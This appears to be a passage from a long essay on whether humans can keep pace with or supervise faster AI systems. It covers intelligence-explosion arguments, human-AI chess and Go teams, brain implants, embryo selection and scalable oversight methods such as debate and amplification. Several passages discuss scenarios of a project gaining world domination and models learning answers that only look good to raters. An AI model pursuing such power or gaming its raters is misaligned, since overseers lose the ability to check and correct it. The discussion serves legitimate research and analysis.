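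Forty times is still far too fast for a human supervisor to follow. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 24 minutes to read what this model wrote in one. Companies can also run many copies of a model at once, and keeping up with a thousand copies would take 24,000 people reading without a break. For systems like these, Bostrom's point about copying matters more than his comparison of neurons with transistors. His idea of shared memory fits them less well, because copies share what they learned in training, but what one learns in a conversation does not automatically reach the others.

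### Waiting for the world

Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence was a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (This is slightly generous, since a cup that falls one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at that speed.)

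The teacup is meant to show how fast the emulation is, but the cup still falls at its usual speed. Many other processes a project might depend on, such as the growth of cells or the delivery of a machine part, would also go no faster. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this objection at the time. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to the next chapter, reports that he thought faster thinking would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

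Let w be the share of a project's time spent waiting for the physical world, and let s be the factor by which thinking speeds up. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

The part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can be done, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A project might take 100 weeks, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the experiments still take 10 weeks, so the whole project goes about 9.9 times faster. Making thinking a million times faster would add little, because the overall speedup can never reach 10 times.

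A clever mind might reduce the waiting by simulating some experiments, running others at the same time or learning more from each result. If waiting made up only 1% of a project, thinking 1,000 times faster would make the whole project about 91 times faster. Some work, such as pure mathematics, involves hardly any waiting, but a trial to see whether a drug still works after five years has to run for five years.

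A tenfold gain would still be hard for people to keep up with, because a decade of change would happen in a year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions would have to deal with such change much faster than they were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The fast team would also keep its advantage over slower rivals despite the bottleneck. In the example, it would need about 10 weeks and a human team 100, although both would wait equally long for their experiments.

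### When improvement feeds on itself

So far the fast mind has stayed the same. Bostrom also wanted to know how quickly a machine might go from human level to far beyond it, and he divided the effort by the difficulty:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether it comes from people or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort brings little gain. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to contribute most of the effort itself.

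If effort after the crossover grows in proportion to intelligence, I, then the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and hyperbolic if each improvement makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence grows linearly even though the machine is doing its own research.

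Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low. Researchers might be missing only one insight when everything else was ready. A project could buy more hardware, and a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the whole internet. He also expected a system near human level to attract money and talent. He concluded that the step to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, although he did not rule out decades or longer.

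Grace did not find this convincing. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance. She thought the most controversial step was the claim that progress before the crossover would be explosive or that the crossover would be near. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, but its employees spend only 0.5% of their working time searching, so the company saves 0.05% of their working time and its next improvements arrive very slightly sooner. To get a strong feedback loop, Google would have to supply most of what its own employees need.

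She also looked at renewable energy, where government funding had jumped in the early 1980s, and found surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of technical progress. A single technology is weak evidence, but it counts against assuming that results will increase in proportion to interest.

A commenter on the guide also objected to the idea that an AI would suddenly absorb the internet, asking why a machine that could read at a human level would not have already read most of the internet while learning to do so. Language models later developed much as the commenter expected. They learned from enormous amounts of online text long before anyone could call them superintelligent, which partly used up that source of sudden gains.

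The philosopher David Chalmers had separated the question of speed from that of intelligence four years before Bostrom's book. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued from three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI beyond human level, and that will lead to superintelligence. He noted that this intelligence explosion need not come with a speed explosion, in which each generation of machines arrives sooner than the last.

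Chalmers's argument for how AI would surpass human level relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of building intelligence that people can improve to produce more intelligence. The New Atlantis, reporting on a talk he gave in 2009, notes that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation qualifies. Parents can produce a child as intelligent as themselves, but having more children does not make the species more intelligent. Brain emulation likewise reproduces existing intelligence. Fast hardware would make an emulation weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, but someone would still have to discover how to make it better.

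The last premise requires that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as capable as the starting point. If the gains shrink quickly enough, the series stalls, as it could in Good's argument. Chalmers's argument therefore depends mainly on the method and on the returns to intelligence, which cannot be inferred from the speed of a transistor. He also allowed that disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process, whereas Vinge had treated it as unstoppable if it was possible at all.

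### Whether one project could outrun the world

A machine can be far ahead of every individual without being able to defeat humanity. Bostrom called a lead large enough to do so a "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with this advantage might use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major coordination problem between countries.

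Whether a lead is unbeatable depends on how far ahead the leader is when it becomes powerful. Bostrom found that in past technological races, the leading project was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. A lead that short can become an enormous lead in ability, but only if growth is very fast. Suppose two AI projects follow the same path six months apart. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is only 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

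In a reply he contributed to the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hiding them. A small group that keeps its invention secret also has to do further research without the rest of the world's help. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to raise its productivity about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely.

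One commenter objected that a project would not need most of the world's economy, since it might be enough to control the armed forces or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that if a company grew rich enough to threaten governments, they would be more likely to seize its property than to lose their own. Another commenter pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others noted that the invaders had help from disease and local allies. The conquests are therefore a poor example of technology winning by itself, though an AI could also look for human allies.

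Grace added that AI systems could together do more than all of humanity without any of them having a decisive advantage, because different people might control them. So even if people could not compete with AI in any field, there might be no single system that could dominate the others.

A decisive advantage would be harmful only if its owner used it badly. Bostrom thought it would be very difficult to give a superintelligence a sense of morality. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, particularly disputed this claim in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014).

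The economist Robin Hanson had criticized the idea of a single runaway project in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" stands for a very rapid increase in an AI's abilities. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements secret, and then suddenly dominates most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan could work.

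Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would make it faster to build more tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had correctly foreseen much of the future and had a head start of many years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

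Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not redesign their brains. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection produced cats, but cats do not improve natural selection. Similarly, people invented science, but the human brain has stayed much the same since the beginning of farming. In his view, an AI that could rewrite its own design would be the first to improve the intelligence making the improvements, so past growth would be a poor guide to what happened next.

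Hanson replied that economists had long studied systems in which improvements feed one another. Such systems usually grow exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Two factors that speed each other up can in theory race towards infinity, but real systems have dozens of interacting factors, and some slow the others down. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had each brought a jump, and he thought the three were of similar size. Hanson had far more data, but all of it came from a world in which human brains did the research, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what would happen when they no longer did.

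They also disagreed about how much room there was for improvement above human level. Yudkowsky thought there was plenty, because human thinking has obvious flaws. Scientists follow false leads and cling to bad ideas, and he estimated that avoiding such waste could speed up the thinking part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can see a flaw, and so know that a better design exists, without knowing how hard that design is to find. For example, someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to build a car.

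Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, on whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. By Hanson's account in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave his win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

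In 2008 Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth of about twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. That is about sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He expected an AI to need some years to reach the critical point, and said his argument would hold equally well if the rise after that took two years instead of a week.

The difference is large for people trying to intervene. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the project would still be in one place, and that keeping it secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

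## 1997 to 2026: keeping up by teaming with machines or upgrading people

People who expect machines to out-think them have proposed two ways to stay competitive: working with machines as partners, and improving the human brain or its connection to computers. Chess is the longest test of partnership because computers overtook the best players in the 1990s, and tournament results show clearly who wins.

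### How the human partner stopped helping at chess

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer, which evaluated 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Computers seemed to be good at the parts of chess that people found hard and bad at the parts they found easy. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay that this made him wonder how well a person and a computer might play as partners.

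In June 1998 Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult chess software on a PC. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. This time they drew 3–3. The software flagged tactical blunders for both players, which cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. The match showed that a shared tool can make two people more equal, but neither human-computer team played against a computer on its own.

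In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. By Kasparov's account, Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that three grandmasters, helped by computers and colleagues, knocked out all of the mostly computerised opposition except ZackS. ZackS won the tournament and turned out to be two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to look deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

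This was one tournament, and an entrant running Hydra won the next in the series. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The freestyle entrants chose the move that engine ranked best more often, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. They did slightly worse than the computers on average error size, mainly because one series of computer matches gave the engines more time. Human help probably still improved play in those years, but Regan's figures do not show the overwhelming advantage that Kasparov described.

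The advantage disappeared as the engines improved. At a freestyle event in 2017, an engine finished first and the best team of a person and a computer came third. The economist Tyler Cowen explains why in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Human partners had rarely added their own chess judgement. They mainly decided which program to follow when two disagreed, and this no longer made sense once the engines were strong enough. Choosing between programs later became useful again because engines now worked on quite different principles, but by then a program was doing the choosing. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten versions of their chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. If one version got stuck, the system turned to another, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

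By 2025 an engine could beat a top player easily even with a large handicap. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that an engine starting each game without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz. In chess's rating system, that score corresponds to a lead of about 340 points, roughly the difference between Nakamura and an ordinary international master. Blitz favours computers because they calculate quickly, so the engine's lead would probably be smaller in a slow game.

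### Players who improved without catching up

Human chess players improved during these years. Kasparov notes that anyone with a PC could now practise at home against a top-level opponent, and that young players could absorb patterns from millions of recorded games. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at fifteen, and his record stood until 1991. By 2010 other players had broken the record twenty more times, lowering it to twelve.

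The board game Go allows a better before-and-after comparison than chess because the change came suddenly. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined how human play changed afterwards. They collected more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move led to a 55% chance and the player's to 52%, the player had given up three percentage points.

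Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves not previously recorded in the same situation, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs freed players from traditional strategy and encouraged them to explore. Copying could explain part of the improvement, since a move learned from a program also counts as new the first time a professional plays it. In either case, the players improved against a fixed standard, one program's evaluations. They did not close the gap with the best programs, which were also improving.

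People have beaten a superhuman Go program since then, but with help from another machine. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. It revealed that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones connected in a ring, and often failed to detect that they were in danger until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play. A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a flaw that a person can exploit, but in this case people needed a program that could play millions of games against KataGo to find it.

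Playing better is also different from understanding why a machine plays as it does. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without studying human games, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.
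2. They discarded concepts that already described human games well.
3. They kept only those that a second, weaker network could learn from examples.
4. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after seeing the solutions. They had seen only moves, with no explanation in words, so they had to work out the ideas themselves. With so few players, practice at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle may account for some of the gain. The third step removed every concept that was hard to teach, so the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. Still, some of the best players in the world learned something new from a machine that none of them could beat.

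### What experiments on human and AI teams have found

Outside board games, researchers have compared people, AI and teams of the two on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of all three.

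To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would outscore about 74% of people working alone but would reach only about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo scores.

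The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance above both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below the AI's own level, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same group of researchers:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
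| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so that person's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones mattered a great deal.

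A simple calculation shows why a stronger AI leaves less for its partner to contribute. Suppose the person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. The person can rescue the team only when the person is right and the AI is wrong, which happens with probability

h(1 − a).

If mistakes were independent, people would have been right and the AI wrong on 0.55 × 0.27, or about 15%, of the hotel reviews, so a team that always knew which to believe could have reached 88% accuracy. When the two disagreed, the AI would have been right 69% of the time, so people who could not tell which cases it had wrong would have done best by always accepting its answer. If the AI were right 99% of the time, choosing perfectly between the two answers would add only about half a percentage point, and the AI would be right in nearly 99% of disagreements. Real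 mistakes are rarely independent. People can add even less if they and the AI find the same cases hard, and more if they find different cases hard. The chess engines of the 2010s made few mistakes that a human partner could catch.

Results also varied by type of task. Teams did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27, when they had to choose between fixed options, and better, by 0.19, when they had to create something, such as text or an image. But only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, and the average gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a human idea with a lot of routine filling in, which the AI can do. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, too few to establish whether that helps.

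Those experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which let them cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35. That loss is bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Teams that divided the work between person and AI did better this time, although the data can't show that dividing it was the cause. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Peer-reviewed experiments also usually test models that are out of date by the time the results appear.

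Better training for the human partner might help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the papers in the 2024 analysis. They found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people got explanations from the AI and the correct answers afterwards, teams tended to beat the better partner by 0.3, although the range of uncertainty included zero. When they got explanations but no correct answers, teams trailed the better partner by 0.31. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments might explain these results.

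This remedy works only if someone knows the correct answer. A doctor can often learn from a later test whether a diagnosis was right, and a chess player finds out who won. But when an AI proposes a strategy for a company or a policy for a country, the results may take years, and nobody will see what another choice would have led to. Since 2016, researchers have worked on ways for people to supervise AI in such cases, often with help from more AI.

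The losses in these experiments do not alone justify removing people. An employer may keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons, or because the AI does not share the values at stake. The useful comparison is then between people with and without AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from teams, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. AI has made people better at many kinds of work, but to compete with an AI, a person has to contribute something it lacks. The evidence suggests that this gets harder as the AI improves.

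### Musk, Kurzweil and the case for merging

Some people think human-machine teams are limited by the connection between the partners, because a person can only read, talk and type. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that people will keep up with machines by merging with them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects that in the 2030s tiny devices will link people's brains to computers, adding layers of thinking that run outside the skull. The machine part of a person's mind could then improve as fast as other machines do. He expects this to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

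Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, makes a narrower argument that people communicate too slowly. He has described the company's long-term purpose as building a fast link to the brain so that "we can be symbiotic with AI". He says "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to express what a person is thinking. His argument depends on people forming thoughts much faster than they can express them, and on a better connection removing that limit.

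Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, dispute this assumption in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and call it "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people take in information, think and act at only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits can identify one of 1,024 possibilities.

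Their simplest example is a skilled typist copying a text at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten characters if a word has five. There are 26 letters and a space to choose from, which would suggest almost 5 bits per character and nearly 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. On average, each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is

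2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

If the text is a random string of letters, the typist can no longer rely on the patterns of English and slows down sharply.

Slow fingers might explain the typing result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which means that the inspection has to capture 65 bits. Memory contests give similar figures:

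| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The senses take in far more than the ten bits per second that people use. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion. Even rounded down to a billion, that is 100 million times what people use, and neuroscientists do not know why people use so little.

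### What the ten-bit estimate leaves out

Other researchers mostly dispute what the number includes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a vastly higher rate. But he was convinced by their case for conscious tasks, where people hope to keep up with AI.

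The exact value is also uncertain. Zheng and Meister's own survey puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39. The speech figure comes from a study of 17 languages that took little account of context. "Protein" is a surprising word on its own, but much less so in a sentence about eating fish. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word in recorded conversations was, given about the previous half minute of talk, and got about 13 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider estimates of this kind accurate to about an order of magnitude.

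The comparison with AI changes little whether the true figure is 10 or 50 bits per second. A single copy of a language model writing 100 words a second produces 500 bits per second, calculated the same way as for the typist.

Bits per second do not measure how good a thought is, though. A grandmaster choosing among 32 legal moves communicates at most five bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour. Someone who approves or rejects an AI's plan communicates one bit. People could therefore steer a much faster system with very few bits if they knew enough to choose well. But they would first have to take in the relevant information, which is also slow.

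### Faster implants and slower thoughts

If Zheng and Meister are right, a fast implant would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits per second, no faster than he could by telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may not be able to bypass.

Zheng and Meister's measurements cannot rule out a hidden stream of faster thought, because they all come from people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang starts from this gap in a July 2026 paper, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, and separates the signals an implant can record, the mental states a computer can infer from them, and the messages a person means to send. More electrodes increase the signals recorded and can improve the inferences. But a decoder may pick up a word that someone considered and rejected,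 or an action they were about to cancel, so the person still has to select and confirm what they mean to send.

Jiang concludes that better implants will bring gains at first by bypassing damaged nerves, reducing errors and saving physical effort. The gains will probably shrink after that, as the time people need to form and confirm their intentions becomes the limit. For example, a writer who produces 20 words a minute but can type 120 spends only 10 seconds of each minute typing. An implant that made typing instantaneous would cut the time for those 20 words from 60 seconds to 50, making the writer 1.2 times as fast.

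Jiang is also sceptical about uploading skills. Playing the piano depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and sense of touch, so a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist would not fit another. Stimulating the brain might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. That would help people keep up much more than faster typing, and neither paper shows that it is impossible.

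Existing implants help people with paralysis communicate at closer to ordinary speeds. Zheng and Meister describe one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, half the typist's pace. Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The company reported that the recipient, Noland Arbaugh, moved a cursor at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. Devices worn outside the skull are far slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, headband users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 to 6 for the mouse. These pointing scores measure how quickly people hit targets, so they are only roughly comparable with the figures for text.

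Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in the subject, accepts that human thought is limited to 10 to 50 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that the screen of a 1989 Game Boy could display the decisions of more than 27,000 people at once, even at 100 bits per second each. He also doubts that feeding more data to the senses would speed up thinking, since they already take in far more than people use. He defends richer implants because people want to see and move for themselves instead of having a computer describe the world and act for them. That is a good reason to build them, but it has little to do with competing with AI.

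Kurzweil's version of merging is harder to test, because the added machinery would do some of the thinking. It could face the same problem as human-machine chess teams. If the machine part became much faster and more capable than the brain, the brain would slow the merged mind down, and a rival system without a brain could pull ahead. The merged person might still be far ahead of other people. Whether that would count as people keeping pace depends on how much the brain still contributed to decisions.

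### Selected embryos and copied brains

Biological enhancement would make the brain itself more capable. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what parents could gain by choosing among embryos in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, published in 2014. They assumed that the genetic differences a test could detect between a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The expected gain is then 7.5 multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo usually exceeds the average:

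| Number of embryos | Best embryo above average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations | 18.8 points |

Selecting from ten times as many embryos yields much less than ten times the gain. The estimate also assumes genetic tests much better than those available at the time. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting embryos with existing tests would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points.

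Shulman and Bostrom also discussed repeating embryo selection in a laboratory. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a chosen embryo, combine them to make new embryos, and choose again, fitting several generations into a few years. Researchers have grown mouse eggs and sperm from stem cells. If the method worked in people, the gain could be far larger than from a single round, but the children would still have to grow up.

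Embryo selection would do nothing for people already alive, and someone born from an embryo selected in 2026 would be unlikely to start work as a researcher before about 2050. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Nobody knows how long this trend will last, but it would have to slow greatly for embryo selection to keep people competitive.

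Brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, set out the requirements. Researchers would have to scan a brain in very fine detail, turn the scans into a working model, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. Besides the wiring, the model would have to reproduce how each connection behaves and how it changes with learning.

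An emulation on fast hardware might match AI's speed, but it would be a copy, and people with biological brains would be no faster than before. Emulation and enhancement also seem to need decades of work. AI could shorten that time by helping with the neuroscience and genetics, but the upgrades would then probably arrive after AI had overtaken the people meant to use them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, therefore wants to halt the development of more capable AI first and use the time to make people more intelligent.

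## 2016 to 2026: whether weaker supervisors can check stronger systems

People who cannot compete with AI, even with implants or better genes, may still be able to check its work. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor, often with help from AI, judge the work of a stronger system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others.

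AI companies already depend on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they rate highly. This works when raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but otherwise the model learns to give answers that look good to raters even if they are bad.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

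Someone who tries each prime number in turn needs 24 divisions to find that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but anyone given the two factors can check them with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply the factors in an instant, but finding them can take years of computing time.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this distinction between solving and checking to human supervisors. A person may have no idea how to make a robot do a backflip but can easily see whether it has done one.

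*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure for accepting an AI's claim without understanding it. The claim must pass a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass five checks about one time in a thousand.

Many tasks have no such definite result to check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Although a single bad result proves a program unsafe, proving it safe may require an argument about everything it could ever do.

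Long plans have a similar problem. A reviewer who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of judging all 200 steps of a plan correctly, and the mistake may lie in how the steps fit together. Vague goals are hard to check because nobody has written down what success would be. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as fields where AI has lagged for lack of automatic checks. Even a simple plan can be hard to check if some of its effects show only years later, as with company strategy or public policy.

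### Breaking a task into parts

If a task is too big to judge, people can try to divide it into pieces that they can judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2018, turns this into a way of training AI:

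1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. The AI learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved AI to tackle harder questions in the same way.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a 400-page contract is risky. Forty assistants could each read ten pages and report what they find. But a definition on page 380 may make a clause on page 12 risky, and no assistant sees both pages. Amplification therefore depends on the person knowing how to divide the question, which may require the understanding that the person lacks. Mistakes in the answers to the parts can also carry through to the final answer.

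### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI to find the first one's mistakes. Two equally capable systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. One wins only if the other loses. In their example, two systems called Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither system predicts that it can change the judge's mind again.

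The judge never hears most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. Because each debater chooses the best line of argument for its side, one short exchange can stand in for a huge number of possible ones. Similarly, a beginner who could not evaluate any single move in a game of Go can learn which of two masters is stronger from the final score.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show which problems debate could let a judge settle. A judge working alone can settle questions of the form "is there an answer that passes my check?", which make up the class NP. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle "is there an answer that survives every objection?", and a further turn lets the first side rebut the objection. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem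 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is far larger than NP.

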